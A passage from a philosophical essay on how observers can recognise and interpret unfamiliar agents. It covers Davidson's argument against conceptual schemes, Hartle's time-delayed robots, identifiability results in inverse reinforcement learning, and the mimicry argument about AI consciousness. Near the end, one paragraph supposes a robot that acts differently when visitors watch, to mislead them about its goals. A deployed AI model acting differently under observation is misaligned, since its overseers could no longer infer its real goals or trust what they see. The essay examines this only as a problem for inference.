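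Other translations fit this behaviour equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts still attached to one another, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at some of its parts and at its present stage. The linguist could point to the ears and then to the feet and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but she would first need to know which local phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase could also mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answer "yes" fits rabbit parts as well as rabbits.

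Quine concluded that conflicting translations can fit everything people say and do, and that no further fact makes one of them right. A linguist could use any of these translations to warn people that a rabbit was eating their beans. A concept would be untranslatable only if no translation worked, and Quine's argument gives no reason to expect that. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), a collection of essays, the philosopher Donald Davidson accepted Quine's thesis. He compared the choice between translations to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. But he denied that we could ever find a language nobody could translate.

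### Davidson's argument in steps

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the view that different languages or scientific theories can embody schemes too different for translation. He found this view in the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated" but used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, similarly used modern terms to describe how scientists thought before a scientific revolution. The core of Davidson's argument runs as follows:

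1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, and two languages express the same scheme if we can translate each into the other.
2. An agent with a radically different scheme would therefore speak a language that we could not translate into ours.
3. To treat an agent's sounds as speech, we have to credit it with many precise beliefs and intentions.
4. We can't identify those beliefs without understanding its words, and we can't understand its words without knowing a good deal about what it believes.
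5. The only way to start is with *charity*, which means assuming that most of the sentences it accepts are true by our own standards.
6. If this works, we find broad agreement and can translate. If it doesn't, we have no grounds for saying that the agent is speaking or what it believes.
7. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that an agent had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

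Davidson called the task in steps 4 and 5 *radical interpretation*. The interpreter works out what a speaker means and believes at the same time, starting from which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances.

He illustrates it with a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the smaller mast's position. But if her eyesight is good and she has a clear view, she more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We reinterpret her word so that we can credit her with a sensible belief. With an unknown language, an interpreter has to do this for almost every sentence at once.

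The principle of charity allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, such as when a speaker in bad light takes crumpled paper for a cat. But the interpreter can recognise a mistake only after matching most of the speaker's sentences with the circumstances that make them true.

### Complete and partial failure

Translation would fail completely if we could not translate any significant range of a language's sentences. Anyone who thinks this could happen needs a way to recognise a language without translating it. Davidson considers two suggestions, that a language's conceptual scheme *organises* the world or experience, and that it *fits* them.

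Donald Davidson compares organising the world to organising a wardrobe, which means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone told to organise the wardrobe itself, not the things in it, would not know what to do. A language likewise needs separate things to organise. If these are things like losing a button or hearing an oboe, the language already divides experience much as ours does.

As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a definition of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." If we give the definition in English, the second half of the statement has to translate the German sentence into English.

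This is the least convincing part of the case. Tarski's requirement concerns what a definition of truth for a particular language must achieve. It doesn't rule out supposing that an untranslatable sentence is true. We can suppose that most of the sentences in an undeciphered letter are true without knowing what any of them mean. Davidson could answer that this assumes someone could translate the letter. Either way, the argument from charity doesn't depend on Tarski.

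Partial failure, where we can translate some sentences but not others, is much easier to imagine. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) discusses an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they called a gas in which things burned especially well "dephlogisticated air". The phrase often referred to what we call oxygen, but "oxygen" is not a translation, because it leaves out the claim that the gas lacks phlogiston. Kuhn later defended only this local kind of failure, in which a small group of terms defined in terms of one another cannot be translated but the rest of the language can.

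Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail, since we can use the translatable part of a language to describe the failure. But he thinks we never have to attribute the failure to different concepts rather than different beliefs. If a fishing crew insists that whales are fish, we can say that they are wrong about whales or that they use "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. Davidson concludes that partial failure doesn't give the idea of different conceptual schemes a clear meaning either. He also rejects the claim that everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say that they are the same.

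The lack of a sharp line is a weak reason to give up the distinction. The crew's whales are a borderline case, but someone who has never heard of chess clearly lacks the concept of checkmate, and we wouldn't call that a false belief about kings.

### A second creature and a shared object

Davidson later argued that an agent couldn't have thoughts without another agent to communicate with. One of his reasons concerns the problem raised by the frog, whose internal state responds to flies, to small dark things and to patterns of light on its eye. A child who learns to say "table" likewise responds to a chain of causes, from the table to the light it reflects to the signals in the optic nerve. Nothing in the child's response singles out the table as what the word is about.

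Now suppose a teacher is also looking at the table. Her chain of causes and the child's both include the table, but the light entering their eyes and the signals in their nerves are separate. She rewards the child for making the right sound when the table is there, and the child responds both to the table and to her. Davidson calls this three-way relation *triangulation*. He thinks it helps give words and thoughts their content, so the child does not simply pick up a meaning that was already there. He also holds that thought requires the idea of objective truth, which only creatures that communicate with others can have.

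If Davidson is right, two unfamiliar agents who met and began to respond to the same things would partly create the meanings they came to share. However, he says his case for connecting thought with language is nothing like a proof. There is also at least one other way to determine which link in a causal chain a mental state is about. Ruth Millikan's theory uses evolutionary history to do this for a frog, and doesn't require frogs to pay attention to one another.

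### Learning and chains of translation

Sankey's main objection is that we can understand a language without translating it. Children learn their first language when they have no other language to translate it into. Bilingual people don't usually translate in their heads. An explorer could therefore live among aliens, learn their language from scratch, and find on her return that much of it has no English equivalent. If she could follow the aliens' directions and tell jokes that they laughed at, that would be good evidence that they had a language. This contradicts step 6. *Schemes and Rudiments* similarly argues that Davidson's principle conflicts with how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

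Davidson could reply that the explorer can add the alien words to English and teach them to others, as physicists did with "quark", so that English would then contain a translation. But this reply changes what the argument establishes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples, and argues that he equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the conclusion that there are no alternative schemes.

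The phrase "our language" allows this equivocation because it can mean either English as it is now or any language that English speakers could come to speak. The claim that we could translate every language into ours is much more plausible in the second sense. But even if that claim is true, agents could have very different conceptual schemes now, as long as they could learn each other's.

Davidson also considers a chain of translations in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This is impossible if the translations are exact, since we could translate Plutonian by going through Saturnian. But small losses can add up if the translations are loose. If each translation lost a random tenth of the remaining distinctions, a chain of 20 would preserve only about an eighth of the original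 ones.

Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If she told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her. This worry doesn't seem decisive, because we could test her by asking her to get a Plutonian to bring us the smaller of two blue stones, and then making hundreds of other requests. If Plutonians kept bringing the right things, we would have good reason to trust her. Suppose she then told us that Plutonians often discussed matters she could follow but not explain to us. We would have evidence of concepts that we could not translate, but not of a complete failure of translation, because Plutonians would still understand our requests about stones through her.

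### People with a permanent mental age of nine

Thomas Nagel objects in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things we could never conceive. He compares us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. There are truths these people can't understand, and beings far more intelligent than us might understand things we can't. If someone with a mental age of nine suggested that some truths were beyond everyone like them, the suggestion would make sense and be correct. Nagel therefore accuses Davidson of idealism, meaning the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive.

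Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks this explains why Davidson's view is counterintuitive but doesn't answer Davidson's reasons for holding it. He also argues that Davidson isn't an idealist in Nagel's sense. His example is a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players explain, using the board, that one of them could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child will only ever follow simpler cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as "king" and "move". In the same way, our language might be able to express every truth, even if we could never understand some of them.

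This is a fair defence against the charge of idealism, but it makes Davidson's conclusion less reassuring, because a translation that nobody could follow would do little to help someone trying to understand a more intelligent agent.

Davidson can also point out that step 7 is about what we could be in a position to judge, while Nagel's claim is about what might exist. They could both be true, but Nagel's example is a problem even for step 7. The nine-year-olds can see that adults build bridges that stay up and correctly predict eclipses. They can talk to adults about food and the weather, so they know that adults have a language. The children therefore have good evidence that adults have concepts the children will never grasp. The agreement that charity requires makes this evidence possible, and it leaves room for large differences.

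### Languages with an unfamiliar structure

In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund asks whether a language could differ from ours in the kinds of meaning its expressions have, not just in its vocabulary. The book opens with an explorer's report of aliens who are as scientifically advanced as we are but whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. After learning our language, the aliens can't believe that reality contains what our sentences need in order to be true.

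A language is alien in Eklund's sense only if it has expressions that relate to the world in some way other than naming objects, describing them or doing anything else that our words do. Many languages that look strange don't meet this condition. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* discusses a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges that has no word for "moon" but has a verb meaning roughly "to moon". Verbs are familiar, so this language isn't alien. Mahant (2025), in a review of *Alien Structure*, describes a "flat" language whose expressions are all of one type and combine in only one way. We might paraphrase its sentence "αβγ" as "α, β and γ stand in relation R to one another", in which case it says something familiar in an unusual form. Eklund thinks the same is true of maps.

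Eklund argues that such languages are possible because it would be a miracle if the languages we know included every possible kind. This makes their existence plausible but gives us no way to recognise one. Mahant notes that aliens could even use English sentences to express alien contents. If nothing in their behaviour reveals the difference, Davidson is right that we could never be in a position to judge that it exists.

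Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, doubts that any language is alien in this sense. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something English can't express. We could introduce a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund answers that our word would not represent the thing *in the same way*. He compares us to people with no concept of a question who can only parrot questions. Richardson responds that we could also stipulate that our word has the same logical form as theirs, or at least preserves what matters about it. He thinks the remaining difference is psychological. We could know *that* an angel's sentence has a certain meaning, but might lack the mental abilities to think the thought it expresses.

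McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, denies that we can form the idea of a wholly alien scheme. To think about the concept of red, I need the concept of red. If I have the aliens' concepts, their scheme isn't alien to me, and if I don't, I can point at an alien and say "that scheme" but I don't know what I am talking about.

This is too strict for the purpose of recognising agents. A beginner at Go can tell that strong players have a concept they call "thin", because those players agree about which groups of stones are thin and play differently around them. The beginner knows something about how they use the concept without being able to apply it. McGinn could reply that this case is not wholly alien, since the beginner and the experts share a board and a game. But any agent we could meet would share at least some surroundings with us. Eklund himself allows that humans might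 be able to learn an alien language.

### Recognising an agent without translating it

Step 1 of Davidson's argument links conceptual schemes to languages, so the argument has little bearing on agents that don't speak. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up at a tree. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat is in the tree.

Couto (2022) explains why Davidson resisted such descriptions. Suppose a dog, Fido, wags his tail because, as we would say, he believes that his owner is home. If his owner is the president and also the tallest man in the neighbourhood, we could equally say Fido believes that the president is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is. Nothing Fido does can show which of these descriptions matches how he thinks of the man. Davidson also held that a belief about trees requires many other beliefs,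 such as that trees have leaves and need water, and it is hard to find evidence that a dog has them.

Many philosophers take Davidson to have denied that animals think, but Couto reads him as a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that they do. She separates whether a dog literally has beliefs from whether attributing beliefs to it helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett would separate these questions less sharply, since he holds that being predictable in this way is what makes a system a believer.

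On either reading, Davidson's doubts concern the content of an animal's thoughts. Malcolm's dog ran after the cat, changed direction when the cat did, and stopped at the tree the cat might have climbed. We can judge from this that the dog is pursuing the cat without knowing whether it thinks of the cat as a cat, as prey or as the thing that ran away. So we can detect the agent and identify one of its goals without translating its concepts. This is harder for Davidson to accept, because his theory counts an event as an action only if it is intentional under some description. But an observer can have good evidence of a system's goals without knowing how the system would describe them.

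Some charity is still necessary. When we say that the dog is after the cat, we assume that it can detect the cat and that its movements suit its goal reasonably well. If it wanted something we couldn't detect and was usually wrong about where to find it, its running might look random to us. But this requires far less agreement than Davidson's interpreter needs, because the observer has to share only a few relevant features of the surroundings with the agent. (Evidence that different learners converge on broad categories makes it more likely that they would.)

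### Robots with a different "now"

James Hartle's imaginary robots show how this works when an agent organises its experience very differently from us. The basic robot, the information user with the row of registers, bases each decision on the newest image and on a simplified model of its surroundings, which Hartle calls a *schema*. In *The Physics of 'Now'* (2005), Hartle changes this design in three ways, all compatible with the laws of physics.

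| Robot | What it uses directly when it decides |
| --- | --- |
| Split-screen | The newest image and one older image, plus the schema |
| Always-behind | One older image, plus the schema |
| No-schema | All the stored images equally |

Suppose each robot stores an image every tenth of a second, and the older image is two seconds old. The robots' behaviour will look purposeful to us if they walk around a wall, pick up a can from a table or return to a charger, because these objects stay where they are and an image from two seconds ago is as useful as a new one.

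The differences become visible when things move. Suppose an always-behind robot with a two-second delay tries to face a lamp that circles it, and doesn't use its schema to correct for the delay. If the lamp takes 40 seconds to go round, the robot will point 18 degrees behind it, and its goal will be easy to see. If the lamp takes four seconds, the robot will always face directly away from it and seem to avoid it. If it takes two seconds, the robot will be exactly one lap behind and appear to follow it perfectly. To identify the goal, an observer would have to see the lamp move at different speeds or compare the robot's movements with where the lamp was earlier.

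A robot with a good schema might hide the delay, because the schema could use the newer images to predict where the lamp will be. We might then notice the difference only in conversation. Hartle expects an always-behind robot to answer slowly and to give outdated replies to "What's happening now?"

Davidson's problem of separating meaning from belief arises here too. Suppose the lamp has just moved from the door to the window, and the robot says that the lamp is "now" at the door. If we translate its "now" as "two seconds ago", what it says is true. But if the robot also reaches towards the door to pick up the lamp, this translation makes its action hard to understand, so it is better to translate "now" as "now" and say that the robot is wrong about where the lamp is. Either way, we can describe its unusual present in ordinary English. Hartle suggests that people could get some idea of what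 it is like by wearing a virtual reality suit that delays what they see.

For the split-screen robot, "now" covers two separate times. If a ball rolls past, the robot sees it equally vividly in two places and might reach for both. One reach would look to us like an attempt to get the ball, but the other would look pointless unless we knew about the older image. Seeing two times at once can also be useful, because the robot could compare the images to work out which way the ball is rolling, much as *E. coli* compares concentrations at different times.

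The no-schema robot would be an impressive conversationalist, since it would recall every stored detail as vividly as the present. But its 600 images would cover exactly one minute, and it would have no summary of anything older. An observer might see it go straight back to a charger it had passed 50 seconds earlier, then search the whole room for the same charger a little later. Both actions would look purposeful, but the second would make sense only to someone who realised that the robot had lost its memory of the charger.

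Hartle doubts that evolution would produce such designs, because what happens next usually depends on what is nearby in space and time, so old images are less useful than new ones. He conjectures that small agents everywhere will divide their experience into past, present and future. If so, "now" would be one of the easier concepts to translate.

The conjecture applies only to agents that are small compared with the distance light travels while their surroundings change. In a tenth of a second, roughly the time people need to tell two visual signals apart, light travels 30,000 kilometres. Two people can share a "now" if they are much closer together than that. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an ordinary robot on the Moon would seem to respond late to everything a person on Earth said. The person couldn't tell from the delay alone whether it came from the distance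 or from the robot.

A large difference in speed can completely hide an agent from an observer. If the always-behind robot's delay were ten years, someone watching for an afternoon would find no connection between its movements and anything in the room. A robot that sensed and acted once every microsecond would complete 100,000 cycles in a tenth of a second. If it moved something and put it back within that time, a person watching would see at most a blur.

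Size has a similar effect. Hartle imagines a galactic empire whose capital receives news from a planet 60,000 light years away. If the empire as a whole were an agent, it would have no single present in which to act. An observer on that planet who provoked the capital would wait at least 120,000 years for a response.

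## What observation leaves undecided and what feedback adds

An observer can be unsure what an agent wants even when its size and speed make it easy to watch. Suppose a cleaning robot with a solar panel always travels from a door to its charger, four squares away in a straight line. A table blocks the line halfway, with a wall on one side of it and a window on the other. The robot takes six steps to go round by the window, through a patch of sunlight. It may want only to reach the charger quickly, or it may want the sunlight too.

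Suppose the charger is worth 10 points to the robot, each step takes away 1 point, and the sunlight is worth either nothing or 3 points.

| What the robot wants | Table | Score by the window | Score straight across |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charger only | In the way | 4 | Blocked |
| Charger and sunlight | In the way | 7 | Blocked |
| Charger only | Moved | 4 | 6 |
| Charger and sunlight | Moved | 7 | 6 |

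While the table is in the way, a robot that wants sunlight and one that doesn't both go by the window, so watching them for another year won't tell them apart. Once someone moves the table, a robot still goes by the window only if it values sunlight more than the two extra steps. A robot that valued sunlight at 1 point would score 5 by the window, so it would go straight across, just like a robot that didn't value sunlight at all.

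### Separating preferences from mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Computer scientists represent a goal by a reward, a number attached to each state or action, and usually assume that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that any other constant reward also fits any behaviour.

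One might hope to exclude such rewards by preferring simple explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity is not enough once we allow that agents make mistakes. An explanation then needs two parts, a reward and a rule for how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, including any errors it makes. The robot's trips past the window fit all of these explanations:

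- It wants the charger and plans well.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- It wants to avoid the charger and always picks what is worst by its own standards.

The last explanation is barely more complicated than the first, absurd as it sounds, since it only reverses the reward and the planning. The habit is also a simple explanation, because any complete explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, and so a description of the behaviour with "and it wants nothing" added can't be much longer than any of the others. Orseau and colleagues' test for agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent usually takes a shortest route to its goal.

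Moving the table doesn't help either, because the robot with reversed wants and reversed planning would behave like the ordinary robot in every room. An observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent makes mistakes before inferring its preferences from its behaviour. All the positive results below depend on such an assumption.

### What a change of surroundings can settle

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) imagine a machine that works for one person on many tasks. It knows the goal of each task but not the general preferences that the person brings to all of them. For instance, a self-driving car may know that it should park but not how much its owner minds boxing in the neighbours. The person always acts optimally, and the machine learns by watching.

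If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the person's preferences by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose each state is worth between −1 and 1 to the person, and one reference state is worth 0. The machine sets a task in which the person can either stay in a state for ever or move permanently to the reference state, with a known penalty for staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5 to them, and the next task can try a penalty of 0.75. After ten demonstrations, the remaining range is about 0.002 wide. Each demonstration covers every state at once, so the number needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

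Amin and colleagues also prove what no task could ever reveal. Two rewards θ and θ′ lead to the same choices in all tasks exactly when they differ by the same amount *c* in every state:

$$\theta(s) = \theta'(s) + c \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Adding a constant to a reward changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so it can't change which plan is best. If two rewards differ in any other way, the machine can tell them apart by setting a task whose reward exactly cancels one of them. A person with that reward would then be indifferent between all plans, but a person with the other reward would not. Amin and colleagues consider the remaining constant unimportant. That is true for predicting choices between states, but the constant could be the difference between an agent that enjoys every state and one that hates every state, and the two would behave alike as long as neither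 could leave.

An observer of an unfamiliar agent will rarely have so much control. If the tasks come from elsewhere, the machine proposes a plan each time, and the person corrects it only if the plan falls short of the best one by more than some tolerance ε. With *d* for the number of states apart from the reference state, the total number of corrections is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

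For eleven states and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065, however many tasks follow. In the worst case, the number must grow with the number of states. The machine may still never learn the person's preferences. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration perfectly and learn nothing more. If no action in a task makes any difference, the machine can't learn anything from what the person does.

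Cao and colleagues study agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. This makes behaviour more informative, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Suppose an animal at a junction takes the left tunnel 73% of the time. With λ for how randomly it chooses, *f* for the immediate reward of each tunnel, *v* for the value of what lies at each end and γ for how much the animal discounts the future, its choices satisfy

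$$\lambda \ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \big[f(\text{left}) - f(\text{right})\big] + \gamma\,\big[v(\text{left end}) - v(\text{right end})\big]$$

If λ is 1, the left-hand side is also 1. The animal may like the left tunnel itself, perhaps because it is warm, or it may like what is at the end. Suppose an experimenter swaps where the tunnels lead without changing anything beyond them. The swap reverses the sign of the last term.

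| How often the animal goes left after the swap | What it likes |
| --- | --- |
| 73% | The tunnel |
| 50% | The tunnel and the place at its end, equally |
| 27% | The place at its end |

In general, an observer of one environment can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that we can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the agent's behaviour. But the observer can identify the reward function up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward function act in two sufficiently different environments, or by watching two such agents that discount the future differently. "Sufficiently different" means that a certain set of linear equations has only trivial solutions. If the environments meet this condition only narrowly, small errors in measuring the agent's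 behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

| What the observer has | What remains undecided about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| One environment and an agent that always picks a best action | Almost everything, since a constant reward still fits |
| One environment and an agent that chooses with a known degree of randomness | One number for each state |
| Two sufficiently different environments and the same kind of agent | A constant |
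| Any environments, but no rewards of known size, and an agent that always picks a best action | A constant and the size of the unit |
| Any environments and an agent whose pattern of mistakes is unknown | Even whether the agent seeks or avoids what it reaches |

Sometimes an observer doesn't need to change anything. If an agent's reward stays the same and the observer knows when the agent's time will run out, watching its behaviour change as the deadline approaches can replace watching it in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that this requires enough variety in where the agent can go. For example, if a bird has to alternate between its nest and a field whatever it does, its choices will be the same whether it loves the field or hates it.

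*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats identifying a reward and predicting behaviour in a new environment as separate questions. The distinction matters for unfamiliar agents because someone who wants to avoid a creature may only need to predict what it will do. Economists also have a reason to care about rewards. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas warned that forecasts based on people's past habits would fail when a government changed its policy, because people would change their habits in response.

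### Finding a common language by trial

The observer in these results already knows what the agent's states and actions are. Two parties who share no language may not know this about each other, but feedback can still help them get something done. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagine that an alien called Alice contacts a human called Bob by radio. Bob wants her help with a yes-or-no problem too hard for him. He doesn't know how to phrase the question or read her replies, so he tries the possible ways of interpreting her one by one and checks the answers each one gives.

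This works only if Bob can check an answer he couldn't have found himself. For many hard problems he can, by asking follow-up questions that would almost certainly expose a false answer. Computer scientists had already shown that such questioning works for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan prove that for these problems, Bob can use one method that succeeds with every helpful Alice. For any harder problem, any method Bob uses will fail with some Alice who would have been helpful to somebody else.

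Juba and Sudan don't require Bob to discover what Alice's words mean. Suppose he has swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", along with "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" and every other pair that would reveal the mistake. The conversation would still make sense to both of them, so Juba and Sudan count it as a success. Similarly, Quine's linguist can't tell whether a word refers to rabbits or to attached rabbit parts, but either translation would work equally well for getting rabbits.

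Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the idea from hard problems to goals in general. A *user* wants to bring about some state of the world and needs help from a *server* whose language it doesn't know. Three conditions matter:

- **Helpfulness:** some strategy would achieve the user's goal with this server.
- **Safety:** if the user's current strategy isn't making progress, its feedback turns negative after a finite time.
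- **Viability:** with some strategy, the user's feedback stays positive.

For each server, some strategy must achieve the goal and get positive feedback throughout, and the same feedback must also be safe. The main theorem is that one *universal* strategy then achieves the goal with every server in the class. The user works through a list of all possible strategies, switching to the next whenever the feedback turns negative. If the user stays with one strategy forever, safety guarantees that it is working. If the user keeps switching, they eventually reach a strategy that suits the server, and they stop there because the feedback stays positive.

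The user may never know that it has finished, since a strategy that has worked so far could still fail later, but it makes only a limited number of mistakes. It also doesn't need Davidson's principle of charity, because it never has to assume that the server's messages are true. It only has to recognise whether it is getting closer to its own goal.

But the number of mistakes can be very large. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala give a bound for goals that come in rounds of fixed length. If the right strategy is number *i* on the list, and the feedback takes at most *b* rounds to become reliable, the user makes at most 3*ib*² mistakes. For a strategy in 1,000th place and feedback that takes two rounds, the bound is 12,000 mistakes. A user with a good idea of the server's language can lower the bound by putting that language near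 the top of the list.

In the general case, no method does much better. Suppose a server helps only users who send it the right 20-digit binary string. Each wrong guess eliminates only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings. But for some goals, one mistake can eliminate many strategies. Suppose the user has to send one of two signals in each situation, and has 1,024 candidate rules for choosing between them. If it always sends the signal that most of the remaining rules recommend, each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so it will make no more than ten mistakes. Juba and Vempala prove that for single-round goals with prompt feedback, finding a universal strategy is equivalent to this kind of learning.

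Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, acknowledge that inefficiency is the main criticism of the theory. Their solution assumes that the server's designers had in mind users with beliefs similar to the actual user's. A practical exchange therefore still depends on what the two sides already have in common.

### The helpful printer

Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a computer that needs to print a picture but doesn't know which format the printer accepts. It tries one format after another until the picture comes out right. The printer is helpful in the theorem's sense because some format works, but few people would call it an agent. Successful coordination with an unfamiliar thing is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent.

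Juba and Sudan's theory fits printers better than people in one respect, because it requires that a helpful Alice still be able to help whatever anyone has already said to her. A printer can print a file perfectly after receiving a thousand meaningless ones, but a stranger may leave after hearing a thousand meaningless remarks, some of them accidentally rude. The universal strategy could also fail with an Alice who is willing to help but keeps changing her code in a way that Bob can't detect.

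The exchange is better evidence about the user, which here is the computer. An observer would see the computer change its messages when the pages came out wrong and stop changing them when the pages came out right, as we would expect if the consequences of its actions guide what it does. The printer never changes how it responds, even when the pages keep coming out wrong.

To find out whether the server is an agent too, we could make its usual response stop working. If the paper starts to fall behind the desk, a person who wants to help will move the tray or hand over the pages, while a printer will keep printing. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by how it responds to this kind of change. Even if the server adapts, we need to know something about how it came to respond as it does, because people can build things that only look responsive.

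### Mimics of minds

A child's toy says "hello" when someone switches it on. When a person says it, the word usually indicates an intention to greet somebody. The toy has no such intention, and says "hello" only because its makers knew how children would react. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, call this mimicry and define it by its causes. A *mimic* has a feature that resembles a feature of some *model*, in which the feature indicates something further, such as an intention or a poison. The mimic has the feature because of how a *receiver* responds to the resemblance, taking it as a sign of that further thing.

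The viceroy butterfly is the standard biological case of mimicry. It looks like the monarch, which is poisonous, and predators that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. A cloud that looks like a dog isn't a mimic, because the resemblance doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. If you cross a stream by following someone else's route over the stones, you aren't mimicking them, because you are copying them to keep your feet dry. A child who learns to say "blicket" when a blicket is in view isn't a mimic either, because the child uses the word to indicate the object.

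Schwitzgebel and Pober's Mimicry Argument is that a feature copied by a mimic is not, by itself, good evidence that the mimic has what the feature indicates in the original. For example, a viceroy butterfly's resemblance to the poisonous monarch is not enough to show that the viceroy is poisonous. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the argument to the consciousness of many current AI systems. The first stage of training a language model rewards it only for matching text that people have written. If all the texts had called Los Angeles the capital of California, the model would too, even though the capital would still be Sacramento. Its conversation therefore doesn't indicate consciousness in the way a person's does. The model might still be conscious, but we would need other evidence to conclude that it is.

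Schwitzgebel and Pober, by contrast, conclude that we should treat all aliens capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation as conscious unless we find a striking difference among them. They assume that species with these abilities have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were almost the only conscious ones, we would be extraordinarily lucky. Their Copernican Argument is that we shouldn't assume we are special in this way without evidence, just as we shouldn't assume that we are at the centre of the universe. This still allows that only one in ten of these species is conscious, since our luck would then be unremarkable. They therefore add that if some species lacked consciousness, we should expect them to differ strikingly from the others.

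As a result, an alien and a robot could behave equally well and deserve different default attitudes. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect mimics to be rare among aliens, because mimicry needs a model, a receiver and an unusual kind of selection. This difference is about what we are entitled to believe. It doesn't imply that a system's history determines whether it is conscious.

### How far mimicry undermines evidence of agency

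The Mimicry Argument depends on a gap between a sign and what it indicates. For consciousness the gap is wide, because nobody agrees on a test that would close it. For agency, it depends on what an agent is. Schwitzgebel and Pober define goal-seeking purely as patterns of behaviour, and grant that AI systems may match humans in it. By that definition, a system that convincingly imitates the pursuit of a goal in all circumstances is pursuing the goal. Dennett's account leaves hardly any gap either. Dretske requires that a system's own learning explain its behaviour, and Barandiaran and colleagues require that its goals come from its own organisation. On these accounts, a robot could mimic agency in the full sense, for example by searching for food it doesn't need because its owners find this endearing.

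Mimicry also weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A toy that says "I want to go outside" gives very little reason to think it wants anything. But suppose it goes to the door, finds it shut, tries the window, and then drags a chair across the room to reach the latch. If it does this in many different rooms, its success depends on the doors and latches rather than on how an audience reacts. This is good evidence that it is steering towards the outside, even if its designers built it to amuse people.

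The same distinction applies to how a system acquires its abilities. A chess program that learns only by being rewarded for wins makes strong moves because they win, whereas one trained to reproduce grandmasters' moves so that spectators will think it is trying to win is a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that rewarding language models for correct answers and successful actions makes them less than pure mimics, and say that the argument would no longer apply to models trained mainly in this way. For agency, such rewards matter even before they become the main form of training. If training rewards a system for getting software to work, and the system keeps revising the code until the software works, we can count the revisions as evidence of goal-directedness, whatever we think of its remark that it enjoys programming.

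Mimicry can still mislead an observer about which goal a system has. Suppose the cleaning robot's makers want visitors to think it values sunlight. It might go to the window whenever visitors were in the room, however they moved the table, and visitors using a method like Amin and colleagues' would conclude that it valued sunlight. To find out the truth, they would have to compare its behaviour when they are watching with its behaviour when they seem to have gone. The methods for inferring rewards don't include this test, because they assume that the agent isn't acting for the observer's benefit.

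An observer can also be right that there is an agent but wrong about where it is. Some anglerfish have a lure that looks and moves like a small animal. A fish that takes the lure for an agent is mistaken, although the anglerfish itself is one.

The try-and-drop strategy can itself produce a mimic. Someone who guesses passwords until an account opens ends up sending what its owner would have sent, and the server responds because the password normally identifies the owner. Similarly, an unfamiliar system might try different sounds and gestures on us and keep whichever ones got it help. If it ended up smiling, the smile would be little evidence that it was friendly, but having seen it drop the signals that failed would be good evidence that it was trying to get something from us.

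## Experiments on how people and infants recognise agents

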